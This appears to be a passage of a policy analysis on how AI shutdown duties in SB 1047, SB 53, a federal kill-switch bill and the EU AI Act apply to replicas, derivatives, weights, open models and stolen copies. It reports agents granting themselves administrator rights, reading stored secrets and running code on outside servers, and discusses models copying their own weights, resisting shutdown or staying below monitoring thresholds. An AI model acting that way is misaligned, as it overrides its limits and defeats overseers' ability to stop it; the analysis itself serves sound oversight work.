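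SB 1047 set no time limit for "promptly", but the word applies to the whole shutdown, which is complete only when the last covered copy has stopped. In July 2026, OpenAI found a version of its research model still running nine days after it had linked the Hugging Face breach to its own models. If that version was a derivative, a full shutdown under SB 1047 would have taken at least nine days. A developer could defend some delay because the bill required it to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but it could hardly defend a delay caused by not knowing where its copies were.

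### How the other texts describe the duty

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a covered company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference
- terminate user access
- suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- "shut down such technology".

The bill lists shutting down separately from stopping inference and cutting off users, but does not define it. Courts usually try to give every item in a list some effect, so shutting down should involve more than those two steps. It might include ending training, cancelling scheduled tasks or stopping the software that turns a model into an agent. The bill's definition of an AI system supports including the agent software, since it covers software that operates autonomously by using AI. The bill does not mention training.

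The department would have 90 days after enactment to issue the rule requiring these capabilities, but 180 days to publish standards for shutting a system down, and those standards would be voluntary. A company might therefore have to be able to shut down its model three months before it received official guidance on what that involves. Since disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, a cautious company would prepare for a broad interpretation of "shut down".

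Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and leave its use to the company. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill in September 2026, but Senator Rand Paul objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. They might if the duty applies to every product built on the model. If it applies only to the model's developer, they would not, but the software would still stop working when the model did.

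The stop function in the European Union's AI Act applies to products. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to let the people overseeing a system interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A bank could use this function to stop its loan-assessment tool while the underlying model continued to serve every other customer. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so the dates that now apply may be different.

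The Act regulates the most powerful general-purpose models separately, under Article 55. Their providers must assess and reduce risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot notes in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that Article 55 does not mention an off switch. EU law therefore explicitly provides for a stop function in a hiring tool, but does not include one in the main list of duties for the model behind it.

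California's November report would require large frontier developers to have a Risk Containment Protocol, a layered plan for shutting down their models. According to Wiblin, developers would have to test the plan, have an independent evaluator check it, and look for ways it might fail. His examples are a model that resists shutdown, a model that copies its weights elsewhere, and outsiders who get into the shutdown controls.

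These examples suggest that "full shutdown" has a broad meaning. If a model can copy its weights to another machine and keep running, closing the original service does not contain the risk, so the shutdown plan also has to cover who can read and move the weights. California's proposal would also require state officials to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and to lift an order once the imminent danger has passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A company with only an all-or-nothing switch could not carry out a narrower order, and a company that had deleted its weights could not resume service when the state lifted the order.

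### A ladder of possible meanings

Colgan and colleagues set out a series of escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped control, from monitoring to cutting off electricity. They treat shutting down the model as a single step, but engineers have to carry it out in several steps, and a law could require some of these without the rest. In the table, each step adds to the ones above it.

| Step | What engineers do | What still runs | Which text requires it |
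|---|---|---|---|
| Block new users | Refuse new accounts at the gateway | Everything existing customers use | None as a shutdown; the AI Kill Switch Act treats changes to user access as a lesser measure |
| End all outside access | Close the developer's gateway and those of its cloud partners | Loaded replicas, staff use, work already queued | AI Kill Switch Act |
| Stop every replica that serves customers | Tell the management software to keep no replicas running, then end them | Staff use, training, separate fine-tuned versions | AI Kill Switch Act; SB 1047, for replicas the developer controls |
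| Halt agents and their scheduled tasks | Cancel queued jobs, close the agents' workspaces, revoke their credentials | Programs the agents started on other people's machines | None expressly; arguably the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Stop internal use and training | End the staff's replicas and the training jobs | Separate fine-tuned versions | SB 1047 for both; AI Kill Switch Act for internal use of a covered model |
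| Stop derivatives | Find and end every modified copy | Copies the developer cannot reach | SB 1047, for derivatives the developer controls |
| Lock the weights | Remove permission to load them, or encrypt them and restrict the key | Nothing the developer controls | None expressly; the AI Kill Switch Act requires preserving the weights |
| Delete the weights | Erase every copy, including backups | Nothing the developer controls | None; the AI Kill Switch Act would prohibit it after an order |

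A company can end outside access to a model without completing any of the later steps. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order caused what Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls a "de facto global shutdown". The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, but Anthropic could presumably have identified the US citizens on its staff and let them keep working with the models. The order restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop its replicas or its training, so it did not require what SB 1047 called a full shutdown.

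Ending an incident may take far fewer steps than a full shutdown. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) distinguishes a malicious customer, whom a company can block by account or internet address, from an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing, which may require several broader measures at once. The paper recommends finding the least disruptive measures that would end the incident. This supports building the steps as separate controls, as the federal bill would partly require. The recommendation does not settle what a company must do when it is simply ordered to shut the model down.

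### Whether a paused model is shut down

Engineers can pause a model by holding back new requests while leaving its replicas loaded, or they can end the replicas, which frees the chips for other work. The difference in restart time may be small. At 10 gigabytes a second, a terabyte of weights takes about 100 seconds to load, so a fully unloaded replica could be back within minutes. The condition for restarting therefore matters more than whether the weights are still in memory.

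Under SB 1047, a developer could argue that a pause is enough. The bill sets no minimum length for a shutdown, a cessation can be temporary (as in a cessation of hostilities), and a model that processes nothing is hard to describe as operating. The same argument applies to training, since developers routinely save a training run's progress and can resume it later with little lost work.

A pause should count as a shutdown only if the model stays off until someone has decided, based on evidence, that the danger is over. Otherwise, a developer could comply by stopping a dangerous model for a few minutes and restarting it before anyone had found the cause. When OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations in July, its agents found a new flaw within two days. SB 1047's purpose supports reading shutdown this way, but its wording does not clearly require it.

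The federal bill asks the department to consider requiring a graduated set of measures that lists "suspending" systems and "shutting down" systems separately. In Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), its sponsors described the bill as requiring the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". A company ordered to shut down a system could therefore not safely respond by suspending it.

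The department's rule could sensibly define a suspended system as one that stays ready to resume, and a shutdown as ending the system's replicas, cancelling its jobs and blocking automatic restarts. The rule can't define a shutdown as irreversible, because the company must preserve the weights.

### Older versions and models trained on its outputs

Suppose a developer sells version 1 of a model, fine-tunes it for $20 million to make version 2, and then has to shut one of them down. Under SB 1047, version 2 is a derivative of version 1 because it began as a copy of it, so shutting down version 1 would mean stopping both. But version 1 is not a derivative of version 2, so if version 2 is the dangerous one, the developer could keep selling version 1.

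This is reasonable if the fine-tuning created the danger. But if version 1 has the same dangerous ability, perhaps behind a weaker filter, the developer would have shut down one model and left a nearly identical one running. If the developer uses more than 3 × 10^25 operations to make version 2, it becomes a separate covered model. Shutting down version 1 would then not require stopping version 2, even if version 2 had kept everything dangerous about version 1.

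The federal bill's graduated measures include switching customers to "an earlier version of such technology," so its drafters evidently expected that older versions could keep running. But the phrase also implies that the old and new versions are the same technology, in which case an order to shut down the technology could cover both.

The department might want to treat successive versions as one technology so that a new model meets the revenue test in its first year. But if it used the same definition for shutdowns, an order against the newest version would also shut down the older versions that customers could fall back on. The department would therefore need a separate definition for shutdowns that treats each version as its own technology.

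Developers also use distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an old one. The new model can acquire many of the original's abilities without starting from its weights. Every kind of derivative in SB 1047 is a copy of the original, so a distilled model is not a derivative. Under the federal bill, it would be a separate technology and would need to meet the cost and revenue tests itself.

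A law that covered every model trained on the original's outputs would be far too broad, because people publish those outputs online and other developers collect them as training data without knowing where they came from. A narrower rule could cover models that the same developer deliberately trained to imitate the original. Even this training is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, since a small distilled model may have kept the original's writing style but not its hacking ability. The developer could suspend these models and give them the test that the original failed. This would take longer than shutting them all down, but it would spare models that don't share the problem.

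### Whether shutting down can require deletion

Once the department issues an emergency order under the federal bill, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records) "as soon as practicable". "Shut down" in the bill therefore cannot mean "delete", because deleting the weights would violate that duty, with a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

There are good reasons to preserve the model. Investigators may need to run it in isolation to learn why it misbehaved, and the department has to verify that the company carried out the order. The bill also lets the company challenge the order, but a challenge would be of little use if the company had already destroyed a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

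A serious argument for deletion is that as long as the weights exist, an employee can restart the model, a thief can steal it, or agents with access to the company's systems can copy it. If investigators conclude that nobody can make the model safe, keeping it indefinitely creates a risk with little benefit. But deletion prevents misuse only of the copies the company erases, and it is hard to prove that no backup remains.

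Locking the weights largely addresses both concerns, because investigators can still get access but an engineer can't restart the service alone. To lock them, the company can encrypt the weights, split the key between several people who must act together, and remove every other readable copy. A decision to delete the weights could come after the investigation and any appeal, under a legal power separate from the shutdown order.

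The federal preservation duty starts only with an order, so a company that shuts down its model voluntarily could delete the weights immediately without violating it. SB 1047's shutdown duty did not require keeping the weights either. To keep the evidence available, a law should require preservation from the moment a shutdown begins, whether the shutdown is ordered or voluntary.

### Programs that an agent has already started

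Suppose a customer asks an agent to tidy up its servers, and the agent writes a script, installs it on 40 machines and schedules it to run every night at midnight. If the developer stops every replica of the model at 3 p.m., the script will still run that night because it doesn't need the model. If the agent had instead set up a program that calls the model for instructions each night, that program would fail, unless the agent had given it another model to try.

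Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, thinks a reliable kill switch is almost impossible. He writes in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that an agent's "harness", the software that gives the model memory and instructions and carries out its actions, may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, can exist anywhere on the internet, and can switch to another company's model. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that an agent stops.

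Stopping one model can't guarantee that the task ends. But to do damage, a harness usually needs a machine to run on, login details for the systems it uses and an account with a model provider, and people can cut off each of these. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account.

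This method depends on knowing which credentials the agent has. Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent may hold credentials or accounts that no human knows about. OpenAI's agents had read hundreds of the company's stored secrets. Stopping those agents' models would not have made the secrets safe, because a script could have kept using any that still worked. The agents had also run code on Hugging Face's servers, and only Hugging Face could properly search those for anything left behind.

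SB 1047's definition does not cover programs that keep running after the model stops. It treats an agent as a derivative because an agent is a copy of the model combined with other software, but the derivative is only the copy, not the software around it (the harness). Stopping the copy therefore satisfies the definition even if the leftover programs continue. The federal bill might cover the harness as software that operates autonomously through AI, but it would not naturally cover an ordinary script that an agent wrote and that now runs without AI.

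A developer could not meet a duty to stop every such program. It often doesn't know what the program has done since it started, and it generally has no right to enter a customer's computer and remove it. But the developer usually knows more than anyone else about how the program started. Even when the harness runs on the customer's machine, the model writes out each command for the harness to run, and that text passes through the developer's systems. Unless the developer has agreed not to keep records of this text, it can search them for scripts, scheduled jobs and rented servers.

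A realistic duty would therefore require the developer to cancel jobs and revoke credentials on systems it controls, and to send the owners of other systems a list of what its model appears to have started there. The federal bill already requires a company under an order to notify users, where practicable, of how the order might affect them. A list of unfinished jobs would be a modest addition, and more useful to a customer than a notice that the service has stopped.

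### The narrowest and broadest readings

A developer relying on the narrowest defensible reading of SB 1047 would stop training the model and stop 680 of the 1,000 replicas in the example, including the 600 that serve the public directly and the 80 that serve its staff. It would leave the cloud company's 200 replicas running, arguing that the cloud company controls them. It would also leave the 100 fine-tuned versions running, each of which cost less than $10 million to make, and the 20 licensed copies. It could restart the training and the 680 replicas the next morning.

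On the broadest defensible reading, all 1,000 replicas would have to stop. The developer would count as controlling any copy it could make a partner or customer turn off, and cheap fine-tuned versions would count as copies combined with other software. The developer would also have to unload idle replicas and keep the model off until the danger had passed. From the start, it would have needed a technical way to stop the 20 licensed copies, because a lawsuit would not stop them promptly. Even this reading would not require the developer to delete the weights, stop distilled models or remove scripts from customers' machines.

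The broad reading does more to prevent harm, but a company facing penalties should not have to guess that a court will adopt it. A bill could settle most of the difference with a definition along these lines:

- **Operation** means any inference, for any person, including the developer's staff, and includes keeping a replica loaded and able to accept work.
- **Derivative** means any model whose weights began as a copy of the covered model's weights, whatever the cost of changing them.
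- **Control** means that the developer runs the machines or has a technical or contractual power to have someone else stop the model. A developer that licenses weights must keep a technical means of stopping each copy for as long as the licence lasts.
- **Agents' tasks** are part of the shutdown where they run on systems the developer controls. The developer must tell the owners of other systems what its records show the agents started there.
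- **The weights** must remain intact and locked until a named official or officer records in writing why the model can safely run again, or until a separate lawful order requires deletion.

The rule on licensed copies would have the most serious drawbacks. Some customers run a model on their own hardware so that nobody outside can interfere with it, and a remote stop would give attackers a new target. If a legislature chooses to exempt some licensed copies, such as those in hospitals or military networks, it should write the exemption into the law so that officials know before an emergency that those copies will stay on.

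The definition would also need to replace "promptly" with a time limit for each step, because a single limit long enough for the slowest step would give the developer more time than it needs for the fastest. A bill could allow 15 minutes to close the gateways, an hour to stop the replicas on the developer's own machines, and a day to stop those run by partners and customers. These numbers are only illustrative, and a regulator should set the actual limits after watching developers attempt shutdowns.

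## Copies that the developer cannot switch off

A shutdown deadline is useful only for copies that somebody can switch off. Whether the developer can switch off a copy depends mostly on who holds the weights and whether the copy needs something from the developer, such as a decryption key, to keep running.

### Who holds the weights

To stop a replica on the developer's own servers, staff log in to the management software and shut the replica down. This fails if they can't log in during the emergency or if the model has the same access. In June, OpenAI's agents gave themselves administrator rights over the company's package store. A model with such rights over the management software could restart replicas that staff had stopped, so the emergency logins should be on a system that no model can reach.

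When a model runs on a cloud partner's servers, the partner's staff have those logins. The developer may have only a contract that obliges the partner to withdraw the model on request. Someone at the partner would have to answer the request, even outside working hours, check that it is genuine and have the authority to cut off paying customers. The developer has stronger control if each replica must renew a key from the developer every 15 minutes to keep running. If the developer refuses to renew the keys, every replica that follows the rule stops within 15 minutes. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, California's November report would have developers coordinate their shutdown protocols with cloud providers.

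Some customers run a model on their own hardware, sometimes with no internet connection. The developer can end the licence, but the machine will keep running the model unless its software checks for an expiry date. With 90-day licences, if the developer declines to renew, the customer would keep the model for another 45 days on average. An engineer who can read the unencrypted weights could load them into other software that ignores the date.

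Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot shut down the copies that people download. It can take down its own download page and ask hosting sites to remove the weights, but this only slows new downloads. An off switch inside the model would not help, because anyone with the weights can edit them or the software that runs them.

The developer also cannot switch off a stolen copy, although the police have a particular thief to look for. Changing passwords after the theft does not affect the copy, so the useful controls are those that prevent the weights from leaving. A terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes more than nine days. A replica can still send its answers under that limit, because they are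 text and need far less capacity. But a thief could compress the weights or send them by several routes, and an employee could avoid the network by using a portable drive.

The California Legislature would have required developers to protect their models against sophisticated attackers before training began, and to report a theft or escape of the weights within 72 hours if it increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires a report of unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or injury, so a developer could lose its most dangerous model to a foreign intelligence service and have no duty under that provision to tell the state. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*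 (2026).

A model could also copy its own weights to another machine. This differs from breaking out of a sandbox, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also call an "escape" in *AISN #78*. When an agent breaks out of a sandbox, its commands reach outside systems, but its weights can stay on the developer's chips, where staff can still end the replicas. If the model has copied its weights elsewhere, ending those replicas would not stop the copy. The copy would still need chips, which it would have to pay for or break into.

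The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, unless it happens during structured testing. A developer would have to report the access even if the weights never left the developer's systems. The bill does not list theft by a person, so if an employee sold the weights, the developer would have nothing to report until the copy did something that met another part of the definition.

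### The dispute over open weights

The version of SB 1047 that reached the Assembly's privacy committee in June 2024 defined a full shutdown much more broadly than the final bill. The earlier definition covered every copy on computers and storage devices in the custody, control or possession of the developer or of anyone who operated a large computing cluster. It exempted copies under a licence granted without discretion or separate negotiation, which presumably meant the standard public licences for open models.

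The California Chamber of Commerce found this exception hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". In comments in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), it argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. It said this would impede open release, and it wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable.

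The Chamber was right about the practical effect of a shutdown duty that covered downloaded copies. Developers could comply only by not publishing the weights, because nobody can promise to stop a program on a stranger's computer.

The committee responded by excluding derivatives outside the developer's control. It also explained that a developer could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs the model, so downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The committee's draft still listed "a covered model" without mentioning control. The final bill added "controlled by a developer" to that item as well. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the shutdown requirement does not apply to other people's copies of released weights.

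This change also created the loophole for cloud partners, because the June text had covered copies on a large cloud company's cluster whether or not the developer controlled them.

The main objection to the amendment is that it exempts the copies that are hardest to recall. It also favors companies that publish their weights, since a competitor selling access to a similar model has to build and maintain a way to shut it down. The same argument came up again in 2026 over the federal FRONTIER Act. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks.

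Supporters of open release can answer that published weights let independent researchers examine a model, let a hospital use one without sending patient records to another company, and prevent a single company or government from cutting off everyone's access. They can also argue that if Californian companies stopped publishing weights, an attacker could download a Chinese model instead. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced open-weight models and that researchers think this is narrowing its gap with the United States.

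That last argument is weaker for a model that is well ahead of every open one, because publishing it would give attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Publishing also makes a testing mistake much more serious. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability three months after release, it can withdraw a hosted model that day, but people might keep using a published one for three years.

The committee was right to remove a duty that nobody could perform, but the exemption makes sense only if developers have to meet a higher standard of evidence before they publish a model's weights. SB 1047 partly imposed such a standard. Its ban on unreasonable risk extended to derivatives, so a developer planning to publish weights would have needed evidence about the model with its safeguards removed. Anyone who downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them above the bill's computing and cost thresholds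 would also have become a developer, with their own shutdown duty.

SB 53 does not include the ban on unreasonable risk. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that critics had attacked SB 1047 for its shutdown requirement and for requiring cloud companies to check their customers. It describes SB 53 as taking a "lighter touch".

### Published weights under the AI Kill Switch Act

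The federal bill leaves out most developers that only publish weights. It applies to a company that operates a covered model and offers it "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". These developers don't run the model for anyone else, and a download is not much like an interface. They would also be unlikely to earn $500 million from the model.

It would, however, cover a cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting someone else's open model. This makes sense because the cloud company, unlike the original developer, can turn off the copies it runs.

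The bill is less clear about a company that publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the same model. That company would have to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", and unlike SB 1047, the bill doesn't limit this duty to models the developer controls. Read literally, the duty could include every downloaded copy, which would revive the fear raised in 2024. A court would more likely limit it to inference that the company or its partners run, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding a reference to control.

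When the Department of Homeland Security updates its definitions of covered companies and technology, it would have to consider how developers make the weights available. The bill gives no direction on how this should affect the definitions. The department could exempt open models because their developers can't recall them, or include the most capable ones because nobody else can recall them either. Including them would achieve little by itself, because the bill gives the department no power to block a release and a covered company still couldn't stop downloaded copies.

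### What a computing provider can do

A stolen copy has to run on somebody's chips. If the thief rents them, the company that owns the chips can stop the copy even though the developer can't.

SB 1047 placed duties on anyone operating a computing cluster that could theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that threshold takes 50,000 chips on a fast network if each chip can perform at most 2 × 10^15 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to establish who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. The operator also had to log the internet addresses the customer connected from and keep its records for seven years.

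For the same customers, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models". This was broader than the June version, which applied only to resources used to train a covered model. But it still applied only if the customer used enough computing for a training run, and running a stolen model takes far less computing than training one.

Sixteen chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each can hold a terabyte of weights with room to spare. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, they would need nearly 500 years to perform 10^26 operations. A thief renting 1,000 of these chips would need about eight years. The bill did not say over what period an operator should count a customer's use, but no sensible period would bring either customer within the rule. A thief could also rent from a provider too small to count as a cluster operator.

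Lowering the threshold would bring in more of these customers, along with many ordinary businesses, and the provider would still have trouble telling them apart. It can see the account, the payments, the number of chips and the amount of network traffic. It may be able to infer from the traffic pattern whether the customer is training a model or running one, but it usually can't tell which model, especially if the customer encrypts its files. Comparing uploaded files with a digital fingerprint of the stolen weights would catch only a thief who uploaded them unaltered, because changing a single number changes the fingerprint.

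The provider therefore needs a tip, perhaps from a victim who traces an attack to a rented server or from a developer that recognises its model's behaviour. SB 1047 would have helped a little by requiring developers to take reasonable care that people could trace harmful or other actions to the model or derivative that took them. Once the provider knows which account to stop, it can turn off the machines within minutes, but a thief who has kept the model file can start again with another provider.

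SB 1047 did not specify when an operator had to use its ability to shut down a customer. The penalties were also small, at most $50,000 for an operator's first violation. A cluster of 50,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each earns that much in half an hour. The AI Kill Switch Act places no duties on companies that only rent out chips.

### Chips that need a licence and weights that need a key

Some proposals would build a shutdown mechanism into the hardware. Under one design, an AI chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid licence, a short signed message that the chip can check itself. An authority could stop a machine anywhere in the world by refusing to renew its licence.

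If licences lasted 30 days, a dangerous machine could run for up to 30 more days. Hourly licences would stop it within the hour, but a fault in the licensing service could then shut down computers at every hospital and bank that used the same chips. The chip also cannot reliably identify which model it is running, so the authority would have to know which chips the thief was using. If it knew that, it could often ask their owner to turn them off.

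These licences are still only proposed. Some experts have suggested building kill switches into the chips, but changing the designs without reducing performance could take years (The Indian Express, 2026). Chips already in data centres would lack the switches and remain usable for years after the new designs arrived. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. One risk is that a hacker who got hold of the signing key could turn off a large part of the world's AI computing.

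Encrypted weights are closer to practical use. The developer sends the model as an encrypted file and keeps the key on its own server. Before releasing the key, the server checks that the request comes from a genuine chip running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights inside protected memory, where the machine's owner should not be able to read them. To shut the copy down, the developer stops renewing the key, and the approved software erases the decrypted weights.

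Manufacturers already sell chips with protected memory and a way to verify what software is running, so a developer could start using them with cloud partners and licensed customers now. The developer would still need a key server that stayed up during an emergency and an arrangement for customers with no internet connection.

The protection isn't perfect against someone who owns the machine. In October 2025, university researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server could use cheap equipment to extract secret keys from processors with this kind of protection. The risk is lower with a large cloud partner, which has a reputation to lose, than with a customer in a country whose government wants the weights. Once anyone obtains an unencrypted copy, the developer can no longer control it through the key server. The method also can't help with open weights, because anyone can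 read them once they are published.

### A model with 500 fine-tunes and a stolen copy

Suppose a developer spends $300 million on computing to train a model that earns it $2 billion a year. It sells access through its own hosted service and two cloud partners. Partner A earns $600 million a year from the model, and its replicas need a key from the developer to run. Partner B earns $200 million a year and has only promised in its contract to withdraw the model on request.

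Customers have made 500 fine-tuned versions, each for less than $10 million. Of these, 450 are small add-on files that work with the original model on the developer's servers. The other 50 are complete sets of weights, 40 on those servers and 10 on customers' own machines. A thief is running a copy of the original model on 16 chips rented from a small foreign provider.

| Copy | Who can stop it | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
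|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Developer | Included | Included |
| Partner A | Developer or partner | Included | Included; the partner has its own duty too |
| Partner B | Partner | Included only if a contractual right counts as control | Probably included in the developer's duty; the partner has none |
| 450 add-on files | Developer | Included, since the original model has to stop | Included |
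| 40 complete versions on the developer's servers | Developer | Probably not included | Probably included |
| 10 complete versions on customers' machines | Customers | Probably not included | Unclear |
| Stolen copy | Thief, or the chip provider if someone identifies the account | Not included | Probably not included |

The developer could shut down the 40 complete versions with a few commands, but SB 1047 probably doesn't cover them because its definition of a derivative excludes cheap fine-tunes. The federal bill has no such exclusion. Its cost test is based on the computing used to develop a system, and each fine-tuned version required the original $300 million training run as well as the customer's own training. The same reasoning makes the 10 versions on customers' machines covered technology, but it does not settle whether the developer must be able to stop a machine that a customer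 runs.

SB 53 does not require the developer to stop any of these copies, unless it has promised to in its own framework. California's November recommendations would presumably apply to both cloud partners, since the developer would have to work out its protocol with them. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

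Rewriting the definitions could extend the shutdown requirement to the 40 versions on the developer's servers and Partner B's replicas. For the 10 versions on customers' machines, the developer would also have needed to send out encrypted weights from the start. Neither change would stop the stolen copy. To do that, the developer would have to find the provider and persuade it to act, or ask a foreign government to intervene. Shutting down the hosted service would not make the thief's copy less dangerous, and it could take the model away from people using it to defend against the thief.

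## Setting the conditions for a shutdown and deciding who can order it

California's SB 1047 would have left the decision to shut down a model with its developer. Each developer would have had to adopt a written safety protocol describing the conditions for a full shutdown, but the bill didn't specify what a condition had to contain. This gave developers a reason to be vague. A developer that set a clear condition and then ignored it would have violated the bill, while one that promised to act on "credible evidence of serious danger" could nearly always have argued that the evidence fell short.

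The current safety policies of three leading AI companies set no conditions for turning off a model already in use. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay development and deployment in some circumstances, Google DeepMind's provides for withholding a model before release, and OpenAI's provides for halting further development at its highest danger level. SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks, so California currently has no shutdown condition to enforce against these three companies unless they have committed to one elsewhere.

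### What a usable condition contains

An engineer who gets an alert at night should be able to tell from the shutdown plan whether to stop the model. The plan needs an observable sign of danger, a threshold, a named decision-maker, a time limit and a default action if nobody answers. The table compares a vague shutdown condition with a usable one for an agent that breaks out of its test environment.

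| Part | Vague condition | Usable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Evidence of loss of control | An agent connects to a computer outside its approved list, or gains access rights that nobody gave it |
| Threshold | Serious or repeated | One event that the security team cannot explain |
| Decision-maker | Senior leadership | The incident lead on duty, then a named deputy |
| Time limit | Promptly | 20 minutes from the alert |
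| Default | None | The management software ends the test and the replicas serving it |

In June, OpenAI's responders let a hacking evaluation continue after its agents had given themselves administrator rights over the company's package store. Under the usable condition, those rights alone would have ended the evaluation, two weeks before agents first ran code at Hugging Face. A developer has to guess the warning signs before an incident, so it also needs a general rule, such as stopping any test whose behaviour the incident lead can't explain within an hour.

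Naming a decision-maker matters because people often fail to use a stop that is available to everyone. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Goryachev reports that he is most often asked who may turn off a misbehaving AI agent at 11 p.m. on a Saturday, and how long it would take.

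The incident lead should be able to stop the model without asking permission, and should not face punishment for an honest false alarm. Only someone more senior should be able to restart it, and they should have to explain in writing why the danger is over.

If shutdown is automatic by default, anyone who learns what triggers it can fake the warning sign and take the service down, and a model that learns the threshold can stay just below it. The developer can reduce these risks by hiding the exact thresholds from its models and by requiring two unrelated signs before the whole service stops automatically. One sign can still be enough to end a single test or suspend an account.

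Some shutdown conditions should apply even if the developer has not noticed an incident. A new test might show that a released model has an ability the original assessment ruled out. An outside company might report an attack without knowing whose model carried it out, as Hugging Face did. The plan should specify who receives such a report and how quickly they must check whether one of the developer's own agents was the attacker.

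### Weighing false alarms against delay

Suppose a dangerous event occurs on one day in 1,000. A monitor detects 90% of these events and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days, it produces 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm has about an 8% chance of being true.

Investigating an alarm takes six hours. Stopping the whole service for that time costs the developer and its customers $30 million, and prevents $500 million of damage if the alarm is true. Suspending only the suspicious accounts costs $1 million and prevents $400 million of damage. If p is the chance that the alarm is true, the expected net benefits in millions of dollars are

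full shutdown: 500p − 30

suspending accounts: 400p − 1.

When p is 8%, a full shutdown is worth $10 million and suspending the accounts is worth $31 million. Both are better than waiting, but suspending the accounts, the narrower measure, is best. A full shutdown becomes the best choice only when p exceeds 29%.

A second sign could raise the chance that the alarm is true above that level. If an independent check comes back positive for 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones, a positive result would raise the chance from about 8% to 62%. The developer could therefore plan to suspend accounts after the first sign and stop the whole service after the second.

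If the possible harm is much larger, say $50 billion, and suspending accounts still gives 80% protection, a full shutdown is the best choice once the probability of harm exceeds about 0.3%, so the first alarm would be enough. A developer should therefore act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is mass casualties. However, the $30 million figure applies only if nobody's safety depends on the service.

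These numbers are assumptions, and nobody knows the true rate of very rare events. But a developer that writes down its own estimates can argue about them before an emergency.

The developer may also set its threshold too high because it bears a larger share of the cost of a false alarm than of the cost of a delay. In the example, a full shutdown is better than doing nothing whenever p exceeds 6%. If the developer bears half the cost of the shutdown and expects to pay for a tenth of the damage, a shutdown is better for the developer only when p exceeds 30%. This is a good reason to let somebody outside the company order a shutdown.

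### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's study gives some evidence on whether the lack of such authority has mattered in practice. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules written in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. No stop occurred in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%.

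In 340 of the 972 incidents where no stop was used, a stop existed and somebody could have used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place. Perez attributes 506 of those to missing legal or institutional authority and 126 to missing technology. Missing authority therefore explains 80% of the cases where no stop was in place, but 52% of all 972 incidents.

The coding rules also affect the 80% figure. Perez counted a withdrawal as a stop only if it came before the harm was complete. For example, a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer counts as an incident without a stop, even though nobody outside the car could have intervened in time. The database also probably misses many systems that people stopped before any harm occurred, since such cases attract less attention.

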